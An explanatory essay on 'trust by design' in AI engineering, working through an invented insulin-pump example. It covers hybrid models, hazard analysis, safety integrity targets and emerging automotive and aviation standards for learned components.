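# Trust by design in AI engineering: explicit models and explanations, causal models, modular design and human oversight

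## What trust by design proposes

Trust by design is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which the way engineers construct a system gives people grounds for trusting it. In machine learning, by contrast, developers usually train a system on data and test afterwards whether it is good enough to rely on. André Meyer-Vitali, a computer scientist at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, set out trust by design in *AI Engineering for Trust by Design* in 2024. He intends it for critical applications such as healthcare, transport and energy, where a wrong output can injure someone or cost a great deal of money.

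Meyer-Vitali starts from a dilemma: people want AI systems to make decisions for them without constant consultation, but also to be predictable, verifiable, safe and accountable. A system with no discretion is predictable but of little use in unforeseen situations, and giving it freedom to adapt means it may act in ways nobody expected. He doesn't claim to resolve this dilemma, and describes a trade-off between entirely predictable behaviour and behaviour that is plausible and adaptive. Because AI outputs are often probabilistic, with more than one acceptable answer, he thinks engineers have to move from guaranteeing correctness towards checking plausibility. This is in tension with his introduction, which promises AI systems that "guarantee functionality", but the rest of the proposal is more consistent with the modest aim of checking plausibility.

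He thinks more testing would not be enough. Developers test a trained system on data they held back and use the score to estimate how it will perform in general, but the score holds only for cases that resemble the test data, and the system cannot detect when a new case does not. Under the definition he adopts, robustness is the ability to react appropriately to abnormal conditions. To react, a system must first detect that one of its assumptions no longer holds, which he argues is impossible unless someone has written the assumptions down. That claim is too strong, since statistical methods can flag an unusual input without written assumptions, though they cannot identify for an engineer which kinds of unusual input matter.

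### Learned components, explicit models and hybrid systems

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. Developers typically start with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, sometimes many billions, and an algorithm adjusts them until the outputs match the training examples. Nobody decides what each number means, and reading the finished numbers gives little idea of what the component will do with a new input.

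An explicit model is knowledge in a form that people can inspect, such as equations, rules or a map of concepts. Machine-learning researchers also call their trained functions models, so Meyer-Vitali explains in a footnote that he means the inspectable kind. A hybrid system, also called "neuro-symbolic" or "neuro-explicit", combines learned components with explicit models.

In an invented example, an automatic insulin pump for a person with diabetes has a learned component, trained on other patients' records, that proposes doses from recent glucose readings. It may do this well, but no one can identify which part of it accounts for the insulin already in the body. An explicit model would have equations for how long insulin stays active, and a rule that no dose may take the predicted glucose below a set level. In a hybrid pump, the learned component could propose a dose and the explicit part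 could then reduce or refuse it. The engineers could also use the equations during training to penalise proposals that contradict them. Meyer-Vitali wants explicit knowledge both to exclude impossible outputs and to guide the learning towards realistic ones.

He prefers hybrids because a machine need not learn what people have already written down, and because written knowledge still holds where the training data run out. He gives the laws of gravity as his example. Most engineering knowledge applies less uniformly than gravity. How far a unit of insulin lowers glucose differs between people, and in the same person between a day in bed and a day of cycling, so an equation with the wrong constant will be wrong everywhere. The remaining advantage is that someone can read the equation and find the constant.

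### The principles, and what kind of paper this is

Meyer-Vitali names four principles, which he calls pillars.

- Models and explanations: engineers give the system explicit models of its surroundings, so that people can predict its behaviour and follow the reasons for its outputs.
- Causality and grounding: the system works from causes and effects, where most machine learning works from correlations. Its symbols connect to the real things they stand for.
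- Modularity and compositionality: engineers divide the system into parts small enough to understand and verify, state what must hold before and after each part runs, and assemble the whole from those parts.
- Human agency and oversight: people keep the overview, the final decision and the responsibility, even for tasks they have delegated.

He does not claim to have invented these. Modularity in particular is an old practice in software engineering, and he spends much of the paper urging AI developers to borrow from older disciplines.

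The paper is an eight-page position paper, including references, and reports no experiments. Meyer-Vitali does not build a hybrid system or compare one with a purely learned system. The only equation, Z = 2X + 3Y, illustrates the notation of causal models. He cites other people's work to support his claims that causal models improve fairness, privacy or robustness. This is acceptable in a position paper, but evidence for the four principles, singly or together, has to come from elsewhere.

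In the same year, Meyer-Vitali and Wico Mulder of the Dutch research organisation TNO added a fifth principle, maturity models, in *Human-AI Engineering for Adults*. Maturity models are frameworks that grade a system's development, in this case by how independently an AI system acts in a team and how fully it communicates. Meyer-Vitali and Mulder sketch a use in city planning, with a diagram that links weather and personal values to heating, travel and energy consumption, and again report no experiment. The programme is now based at CERTAIN, the Center for European Research in Trusted AI, a consortium within DFKI that works towards guarantees and certification for AI systems. CERTAIN's short web page, *Method*, argues for hybrids in nearly the same words as the 2024 paper.

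### Trust and trustworthiness

Meyer-Vitali's introduction warns that unless engineers overcome the limits of current AI, the public will stop accepting it and businesses will lose markets. A good advertising campaign could ease that worry by increasing trust, the attitude of the person who relies on a system. It would still fail as trust by design, because it would not increase trustworthiness, the property of the system that justifies that attitude.

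*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust and trustworthiness in terms of a "contract", meaning any stated behaviour that a person expects of a system, such as keeping a pump's doses within a safe range. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to that contract if they perceive it as capable of keeping the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does, so someone who sees no risk is not trusting it under this definition. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. The test is an imagined intervention that changes only the system's capability to keep the contract. If the person's trust would not change as a result, it is unwarranted.

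Their example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better predictors and better-looking interfaces, so across many products good looks and good predictions go together. But a user who trusts a product for its looks would still trust it if somebody put a worse predictor behind the same interface. That trust is unwarranted even when the predictor is excellent and never fails the user. Jacovi and Miller cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

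Raising users' trust in a system without improving the system does harm, because people use their trust to decide how closely to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pump proposes 1,000 doses, of which 10 are unsuitable. A user who reviews every proposal catches 8 of the 10, and the pump delivers the other 2. The manufacturer then improves the display, and the reassured user reviews only half the proposals. If the user now catches half as many unsuitable doses, the pump delivers 6, three times as many as before, even though its proposals are no worse. Too little trust also does harm, since a user who distrusts a good pump may switch it off. Jacovi and Miller call the first error misuse and the second disuse.

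They also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from watching how a system behaves, and is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the system reasons and finding that this matches one's idea of good reasoning. Trust by design relies heavily on the intrinsic kind. Meyer-Vitali writes that we trust AI systems when we understand why they decide as they do, even if we disagree. But someone who doesn't know what good reasoning about insulin looks like gains nothing from seeing a pump's reasoning, however simple the system is. Most pump users are in that position. Their trust has to rest on the judgment of experts, who need something to examine, such as an assurance case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system has a stated property.

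### Whether foundation models understand anything

As part of the proposal, Meyer-Vitali harshly criticizes foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers train on huge collections of text or images, such as the language models behind chatbots. He writes that these models work by predicting which tokens (pieces of words) are likely to go together. He concludes that they contain no grammar or meaning and lack any understanding of truth, facts, or causes and effects.

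Two arguments lie behind this, one of them philosophical. Meyer-Vitali cites John Searle, who argued in 1980 that following rules for shuffling symbols is not understanding them, however good the replies, and Stevan Harnad, who argued in 1990 that symbols need some connection to perception before they mean anything. An argument of Searle's type applies even to a system that performs perfectly, so nothing a model does could count against it. For the same reason, it is of little use to an engineer, because a pump that dosed perfectly would not need to understand what it was doing.

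The other argument is about competence and is testable. If a model tracks only the surface statistics of text, it should fail when the surface changes. A network trained to predict tokens may compute more than these statistics, because the training target does not specify how the network must make its predictions. For example, being able to add makes it easier to predict the last line of a worked sum.

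*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. The Princeton University group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, which use software tools over many steps to finish a task. One set of 165 tasks required web browsing and file handling, and another set of 26 simulated airline customer service.

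Two of their results are some evidence against the claim that the models understand nothing. The researchers made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, and separately changed the names and formats in the tools' interfaces. Most models did nearly as well as before, which is hard to explain if they only remember surface patterns. Recent models were also noticeably better at estimating their own chance of success. Both results are about behaviour on a narrow range of tasks, and Searle could accept them without changing his mind.

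A third result supports Meyer-Vitali. The researchers reworded each instruction five ways without changing what it asked for, and many models did worse on the new wordings. The newest models were generally only modestly better at handling them. A person who understood a request to cancel a subscription would also understand a request to end a plan. A model whose success depends on phrasing does not reliably understand the meaning, but on this evidence it is an overstatement to deny that models have "any understanding". Understanding of cause and effect needs separate tests, because a model may have read the answers to familiar causal questions.

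### The supposed retreat from automated driving

Meyer-Vitali cites one piece of evidence from industry, the automotive sector's "broad retreat from highly automated driving", to show that businesses are already losing markets because of the limits of AI. That description no longer fits robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by early 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year before. Waymo is not a carmaker, so its growth cannot show whether the established manufacturers pulled back. Tesla, which is a carmaker,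 has started a robotaxi service in Austin.

The expansion has run into trouble that supports Meyer-Vitali's wider case. In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways to improve how they handled construction zones, and it began to return them at the end of July. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from every freeway in the state after three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department pointed out that this happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May.

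Waymo then also suspended freeway service in other states but kept driving on city streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It had responded to flooding in a similar way that spring. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes an interim remedy that kept 3,791 recalled vehicles from driving in additional conditions where they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to work. Waymo's has grown a great deal since 2024, but it has shrunk abruptly whenever the cars did something that nobody had ruled out.

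### The premise the engineering argument needs

Meyer-Vitali also writes that it is impossible to predict when foundation models will fail. He presents this as another consequence of their lack of understanding, but the claim doesn't depend on that explanation, and it provides nearly all the support for his argument.

If an engineer could predict which doses the insulin pump's learned component would get wrong, she could send those cases to a person and let the component handle the rest. If she can't, she needs protection that works whichever dose is wrong. She might use explicit limits, checks between the parts and a person who can override the component. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the component understands what it is doing. An electrician can list the ways a thermostat fails, even though it understands nothing. Hospitals may have a second nurse check an insulin dose because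 even people who understand what they are doing make mistakes at moments no one can foresee.

So the premise about prediction assumes less than the premise about understanding, and predictability can be measured. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness turned off where the providers allowed it. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The value is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time; four successes in five runs give 0.6², or 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models. Smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones, which counts against the expectation that unpredictability will fade as models become more capable.

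Better confidence estimates do not remove the problem either. If the invented pump, which gives 10 unsuitable doses in 1,000, attaches a confidence of 99 per cent to every dose, the figure is exactly right on average but does not help the user find the ten. A different pump might attach 50 per cent to 20 of the doses and 100 per cent to the other 980, with all ten bad doses among the 20. Its figures are just as accurate on average, but the user has only 20 doses to review. Rabanser and colleagues use the term "discrimination" for this ability to separate likely failures from likely successes. It has generally improved in recent models on the customer-service tasks, but on the open-ended browsing tasks it has not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it has become worse. The evidence covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, but it makes it defensible to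 say that agents are "not yet predictable enough to do without safeguards" in open-ended work, though "impossible to predict" is too strong.

The weaker premise justifies putting safeguards around a learned component, but it does not show that the safeguards should be explicit models, since a second trained network or an attentive person might catch the same errors. To justify his preference for hybrid systems, Meyer-Vitali must also claim that people can recognize the limits of an explicit model more reliably than those of a learned component. This is plausible for the pump, because an engineer can see from the equations that they assume a user at rest, but she might not notice in time that the user has gone cycling.

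## Setting the safety target: methods borrowed from safety-critical engineering

Safeguards cost money and inconvenience users, so engineers have to decide how much protection a learned component needs before adding them. People who build aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices follow an established order for this. They state the system's operating conditions, list its hazards, set a tolerable rate for each, and use those rates to work out what every component must do.

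A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts two related terms from an American military safety standard. A mishap is an event that results in harm, and risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. The framework, written for the US Department of Defense, requires developers to avoid only "unacceptable risk", since no system is free of risk. Someone therefore has to write down the level at which risk becomes unacceptable.

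The insulin pump from the previous section can serve as the example. It has four parts:

- a sensor under the skin, which estimates glucose every five minutes
- a learned controller, which uses those readings to propose a dose about ten times a day
- a pump, which delivers the dose
- a user, who enters meals, can refuse a proposal and can switch the system off.

The analysis must include the patient's body, even though the manufacturer doesn't build it, because the danger arises there. The numbers in the example are invented and are not medical guidance.

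### The operational design domain

The manufacturer might state that the system is for adults with type 1 diabetes who are not pregnant and are doing no more than light exercise. It might also require a sensor reading less than ten minutes old and no insulin from another source in the past five hours.

Each condition on such a list raises the question of how to tell when it no longer holds. Software can check the age of a reading, but it cannot detect an injection that the user took with a pen and forgot to enter. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, traces three demands to the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448: define the domain, detect when the system has left it, and trigger a safe fallback.

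A fallback is harder to design for an insulin pump than for a car. A robotaxi that leaves its domain can often stop at the side of the road, but if a pump stops delivering insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can be in danger within hours. The fallback would probably have to be a small fixed background dose and an alarm, which would have its own hazards.

A system can encounter situations outside the domain that its manufacturer's claims cover. Kapusta and colleagues remark that a passenger jet is unlikely to land on a highway, but people still expect a driverless car to avoid hitting one that does. The Waymo cars that entered a closed construction zone faced a far more ordinary situation. Excluding hard cases from the stated domain makes a claim easier to support, but it protects people only if something keeps the system out of those cases.

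The learned controller also needs its own defined domain, because it receives its surroundings only as numbers. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) describes the European aviation regulator's approach. Developers start with a concept of operations, define the operational domain of the system, and then define the design domain of the learned part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, applies its own method to airborne collision avoidance and produces a more detailed domain than earlier attempts at the same problem.

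For the insulin controller, combinations of inputs are likely to be the most important detail. The training records may contain thousands of high glucose readings and thousands of moments when a lot of insulin was active, but very few moments with both. A domain that gives a separate range for each input would include this sparsely covered combination without anyone noticing.

### Finding the hazards

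The system can let glucose go too high or too low. Low glucose is the more urgent hazard because it can quickly leave a person unconscious. To find out how the system might cause it, engineers can start by examining the system's components or its commands.

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start from the components. For each one, they list the ways it could fail, the effect and severity of each failure, and how anyone would notice it. For example, the sensor might read too high, or the pump's motor might keep running after it should have stopped. The method suits hardware well because motors and valves fail in familiar ways, and their makers have often measured the failure rates, so the analysis can produce a numerical result.

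Inspecting components individually is less effective against accidents in which every part does its job. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls a team in the 1990s that built a system from reusable components. The components had been documented in good faith, but several were designed on the assumption that they would control the program's main loop, so they did not work together. Inspecting each one by itself would have found nothing wrong.

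Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this sort. The engineers first draw the system as a set of control loops that show which part commands which, and what information comes back. Then they take each command and consider four ways it could be dangerous:

- nobody gives it when the situation requires it
- something gives it when the situation makes it harmful
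- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Here is one row from an analysis of these actions for the pump.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Command | The controller orders a dose |
| Context that makes it unsafe | Insulin from an earlier dose is still acting |
| Hazard | Glucose falls dangerously low |
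| Possible causes | The controller has no record of earlier doses; the pump delivered a dose but its confirmation got lost; the user injected with a pen and did not enter it; the training data contain few doses close together |
| Rule for the whole system | Every dose must allow for all the insulin still active in the body |

Suppose that one unit of insulin eventually lowers this user's glucose by 2 millimoles per litre, and that the target is 6. At noon the reading is 12, so the controller orders 3 units. By one o'clock only one of those units has taken effect, and the reading is 10. A controller that uses only the current reading will order (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 more units. Four units have yet to act, two from each dose, and they will lower glucose by 8, to a dangerous 2. This happens even though the sensor was accurate, the pump delivered what the controller ordered, and each dose was right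 for its reading.

A component-by-component analysis could have caught this if someone had thought to list "ignores earlier insulin" as a controller failure. STPA makes it more likely that someone will, because the second of its four questions leads directly to that failure. It also covers the user, who is part of the control loop, and engineers can start it before choosing any components. STPA also suits learned controllers because engineers need to know only what the controller can order and when an order would be dangerous, not how it works inside.

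However, STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on how complete and accurate the diagram is. If the engineers forgot that users also own insulin pens, the table will have no row about pens. Component failure analysis is better for the pump's motor and battery, where the question is how often they break, while STPA is better for the controller, the display and the user. A manufacturer would need both methods, and neither can show that its list is complete.

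### A tolerable rate

In the example, the manufacturer sets a target of at most one dangerous low caused by the system per 100,000 patient-days. That is 2.4 million hours of use, so the maximum rate is about 4 in 10 million per hour.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the level depends on the tolerable rate of dangerous failures per hour. (Functions that act only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown valve, have a separate scale based on the chance that they fail when needed.)

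| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The target of 4 × 10⁻⁷ falls in level 2. A higher level requires a lower failure rate and stricter methods throughout the design. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a software architect for driver-assistance systems who works to a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, about forty times stricter than the pump's.

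Level 2 is only a comparison, because medical devices do not get an integrity level of this kind. Their manufacturers follow ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers set and defend their own criteria for acceptable risk. IEC 62304, as amended in 2015, divides software into three classes by the severity of the injury it could contribute to. Manufacturers must assume when classifying software that it will fail. The pump's software could contribute to a death, so without independent protection it would belong in the strictest class.

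Choosing a target of one in 100,000 is a decision about values as much as engineering. Among 10,000 users, it would permit about 36 dangerous lows a year. That may or may not be a large improvement on what the same people suffer when they work out their own doses, so the manufacturer would need figures for manual dosing to defend the target.

"Caused by the system" also needs a definition before anyone starts counting lows. If a user enters a meal, receives insulin for it and gets called away before finishing it, the manufacturer could blame the user for the resulting low. It would be safer to count that low against the system, since people do get called away from meals. Otherwise a manufacturer could meet its target by classifying more lows as user error.

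Shaw argues that the confidence a system needs depends on the consequences of failure and on how likely a person is to notice trouble in time. Successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, and she thinks the required confidence should rise with them. For example, a target set for a pump whose user can refuse each dose would no longer be adequate after an update that let the pump deliver doses without the user's approval.

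### From the target to the components

Any of the four parts could cause a dangerous low on its own, so the target has to be divided among them. One possible division, again invented, gives each part a maximum number of dangerous lows per 10 million hours and a requirement that follows from the row about overlapping doses.

| Part | Allowance | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 | Flag a reading when glucose is changing too fast for the sensor to follow |
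| Learned controller | 2 | Use all active insulin as an input, and never propose a dose that takes predicted glucose below 4 |
| Pump | 0.5 | Report the amount it actually delivered within one minute |
| User and display | 0.5 | Ask about pen injections before showing a proposal |

Every allowance is stricter than the overall target. The pump's share, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (0.5 in 10 million), would fall in level 3, although the whole system's target is in level 2. The user has no integrity level. The requirement in the user's row applies to the display, and the allowance is a guess about how people will respond to the display.

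The controller has the largest allowance and is still the furthest from meeting it. At ten doses a day, 100,000 patient-days involve a million doses. The controller in the previous section proposed 10 unsuitable doses in every 1,000, or 10,000 in a million. Even if the entire target were allocated to the controller, all but one of those doses would have to be harmless or be stopped by something else. A user who catches 8 in 10 would let 2,000 through. Many of these would do no harm, because the body tolerates small errors, but nobody should expect it to tolerate nearly all of them.

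Training alone is unlikely to close a gap of that size, and it cannot guarantee that the controller meets the "never" part of its requirement. The engineers can assign that part to a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each dose and can refuse it.

### What changes when a component is learned

None of the steps so far depends on how the controller works inside. A list of operating conditions, an STPA table and a tolerable rate apply equally well to a neural network, handwritten code or a nurse. The difficulty starts when engineers have to show that the component meets its requirement.

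In conventional aviation software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for them, and a reviewer can trace every line of code back to the reason it exists. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies writing the aviation industry's standard for machine learning, explains that this doesn't work for a learned model because the training algorithm produces the detailed design, and people cannot trace the parts of that design to functional needs.

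The specification is incomplete because the engineers can't write down the right dose for every situation. If they could, they would program it and have no need for training. They can write a partial specification, such as the limit of 4 on predicted glucose. A program can check that limit exactly, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes whether the checker is right about the written property from whether that property captures what people need. A checker could apply the limit perfectly and still pass a dangerous dose if it relied on the equations that assume a user at rest.

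Shaw would add, rightly, that ordinary software has the same problem, because much of what people expect of a system never gets into its specification. The difference between ordinary software and learned components is therefore partly one of degree. But one could at least ask the programmer who wrote a conventional dosing program what a given line is for.

A second difficulty is estimating a failure rate for a trained controller. Engineers distinguish random failures, such as a motor wearing out, from systematic faults, which are mistakes in the design. A motor's maker can estimate its failure rate by running many motors, and adding a second motor gives some protection because the two are unlikely to wear out in the same hour. A trained controller doesn't wear out, but if it responds wrongly to a certain pattern of readings, it will usually do so every time the pattern occurs, in every pump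 that runs the same version, and a second copy would make the same mistake.

The rate of harm then depends on how often the pattern occurs. Suppose the controller overdoses whenever a user cycles soon after a meal, and one such overdose in 100 causes a dangerous low. If the average user does this once in 1,000 days, the result is one dangerous low per 100,000 patient-days, which meets the target. Someone who cycles to work after breakfast every day would have one per 100 days, a thousand times the target, with the same controller. So a learned component has a failure rate only for a stated population of users and situations. When that population changes, the earlier figure is little help in estimating the new rate.

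Third, code coverage, a standard measure of software testing, does not carry over. It is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run, and engineers can tell from low coverage that some behaviour is untested. A neural network's code mostly repeats multiplications and additions, so a test with a single glucose reading may run nearly all of it and bring coverage close to 100 per cent. The network's behaviour comes from its trained numbers, which coverage does not measure.

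Nearly everything that determines a learned component's output is data. Even in conventional software, faulty data can cause widespread failures while the code stays the same. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that, as Shaw recounts, disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines. In its first analysis, the company said in effect that it had validated the code months earlier and had released only data.

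### How the standards had responded by 2026

Standards or drafts now address several of these problems, though they differ greatly in how binding and mature they are.

The overlapping doses are an example of harm without a malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses this problem in cars. It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in the system's performance. A typical case would be a camera that has no fault but cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The 2022 edition remains in force, and a working draft of its replacement existed by July 2026.

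ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI in mass-produced vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement. ISO's summary of the draft describes a process that runs from safety requirements through data quality and completeness, system design, and testing to the evidence for a safety argument. The document focuses on machine learning but, according to its scope statement, does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. Developers can use it to identify the kinds of evidence they need, but they will need other sources for the techniques.

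ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies to industry in general. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second case is close to the hybrid pump. TR 5469 is a technical report and, as the certification company Nemko points out, offers guidance rather than requirements.

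Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for the first part, lists the same three uses and says engineers should apply that part together with existing functional safety standards, so a manufacturer would still need IEC 61508 or its equivalent. The series was still unfinished in April 2026, when the comment period closed on the draft of the third part, which contains examples.

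Aviation has gone further in restricting where learned components may be used. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft, ARP6983 / ED-324, covers only models that are trained on labelled examples before use and do not change afterwards. It keeps the traditional hazard assessment and cannot be used for functions above assurance level C. Aviation grades functions from A, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, whose failure has no effect on safety. Level C covers functions whose failure would reduce safety margins or might cause injuries, while level B covers those whose failure could kill or seriously injure a few people.

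If medicine used aviation's scale, the draft would therefore not cover a controller that could kill one patient with an overdose. The draft's limits do allow a design in which a conventional component prevents the worst outcome and the learned one does a less critical job. These limits are a strong practical reason to build hybrids, and they come from people with no stake in Meyer-Vitali's proposal.

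The presentation is inconsistent on one point. It describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but elsewhere it describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The second description seems more accurate, because a model that is expected to make some errors cannot be correct in the usual sense. It also fits Shaw's view that assurances about generative AI have to be probabilistic, and Bosch and colleagues' observation that binary assurance does not suit systems whose outputs vary by chance.

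The committee has worked on the problem since 2019. Its first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee still hoped to publish in June 2026, but by late October 2026 the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A supporting paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has a target date of June 2027.

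The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into levels by the part that people play. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. A pump that proposes doses for approval would be at level 1, and one that delivers them while the user watches would be at level 2. EASA published detailed guidance for levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 (EASA, 2024). In June 2026 it opened a draft for comment that adds level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. Including symbolic AI matters for hybrid systems, because guidance written only for machine learning would not cover their symbolic part.

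These papers are guidance. The first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

In 2026 there was no finished industry standard for learned components in aircraft. Carmakers could follow published documents, though the main one on AI was not yet a full standard.

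### Models without a domain

All of this work starts from a stated domain, which a general-purpose model does not seem to have. The developer of a large language model cannot list what people will type into it, so there is no defined population of situations over which to measure a failure rate. The developer cannot identify particular hazards either, because the model has no fixed use, and the same text may be harmless in a novel and dangerous in a hospital.

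The usual reply is that the model doesn't need a domain as long as the application built on it has one. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". Tan applies the same limit to each small task in an engineering workflow, declaring a set of valid inputs and guaranteeing results only for those. In his trial, a generative model that could have written about anything wrote the program for a three-dimensional model of part of an aircraft wing. A set of 23 fixed checks, which accepted only one kind of object, determined whether the result could enter the analysis. The result passed them all at the first attempt.

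The insulin pump could use a language model within similar limits. The user types a description of a meal, the model estimates the carbohydrate in grams, and the software accepts only a number between 0 and 150. The model has no other connection to the pump. These limits let engineers identify the hazard, an estimate that is too high, and work out its effects. If the user needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, an estimate that is 30 grams too high adds 3 units, which lowers glucose by an extra 6 mmol/L. That could be enough to cause a dangerous low, even with an estimate well inside the permitted range. The engineers still have to find out how often the model makes an error of that size.

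They would also find the outputs much easier to limit than the inputs. People describe food in any language, by brand name, or as "the usual". Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are sensitive to wording, so testing a model on one style of description may reveal little about how it handles another. Tan's guarantees depend on valid inputs, but they don't cover whether earlier steps will supply them.

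The reply is weaker for broader applications. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that AI agents can create and execute new sequences of actions, and that their errors can accumulate from step to step. An engineer can carry out STPA on an agent that has five permitted commands, but if the agent writes and runs its own programs, she can't list the commands in advance and can't begin the analysis until someone restricts what the agent can do.

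## Building explicit knowledge into a learning system

A runtime monitor that can block the insulin controller's doses needs an explicit rule and a model that predicts the effect of each dose.

Consider a new user of the invented pump. Her glucose is 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the unit common in the United States, where 18 mg/dL equals 1 mmol/L. Her target is 110 and her lower limit is 70. One unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50, and 0.6 units from an earlier dose are still active. The learned controller proposes 2.0 units. An explicit model predicts the result:

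180 − (0.6 + 2.0) × 50 = 50

That is dangerously low. The rule limits her total insulin to the amount that would bring her glucose to the target, (180 − 110) / 50 = 1.4 units. Since 0.6 units are already active, the rule caps the new dose at 0.8, and the predicted glucose becomes 110.

Now suppose she has been cycling, and each unit lowers her glucose by 80 instead of the 50 the model assumes. The capped dose takes her to 180 − 1.4 × 80 = 68, which is below the limit. The dose is unsafe even though the arithmetic is correct, because a safeguard of this kind is only as reliable as its model. A wrong model can still be far better than none. Without the cap, the same equation gives −28, an impossible glucose level that in practice would mean a medical emergency.

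### Where the knowledge can enter

The cap is a check on the output. Engineers can also put knowledge into the inputs, the training objective, the network's structure, or a planner that calls learned components.

Changing the inputs is often the easiest way to build in knowledge. To help prevent the overlapping doses described earlier, a few lines of code can calculate the active insulin from the dose record and supply it as another input. The network still has to learn how to use that number, and there is no guarantee that it will learn correctly.

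The training objective, or loss function, is the number that training tries to reduce. Engineers can add a penalty for breaking a rule. With the same user at rest, a glucose of at least 70 requires a new dose *d* of no more than 1.6 units. If the training record contains a dose of 2.0, the loss for doses above 1.6 might be

(*d* − 2.0)² + *w*(*d* − 1.6)²

where *w* is the weight on the rule. The dose with the lowest loss is (2.0 + 1.6*w*) / (1 + *w*). A weight of 1 gives 1.8 units, a weight of 9 gives 1.64, and a weight of 99 gives 1.604. The dose approaches the limit but never reaches it, because the bad record still pulls it upwards. Engineers call this a soft constraint. It makes violations smaller or rarer, and it gives no guarantee for inputs that were missing from the training data.

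A network's structure can guarantee that it follows a rule. For example, engineers could design the controller's last layer so that every possible output lies between zero and the cap. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) describe scientific models built this way, including networks that respect rotational symmetry and others that obey conservation laws. They warn that these guarantees can weaken when the assumed structure is wrong or some of the physics is missing. The cycling user is a small-scale example of the same weakness.

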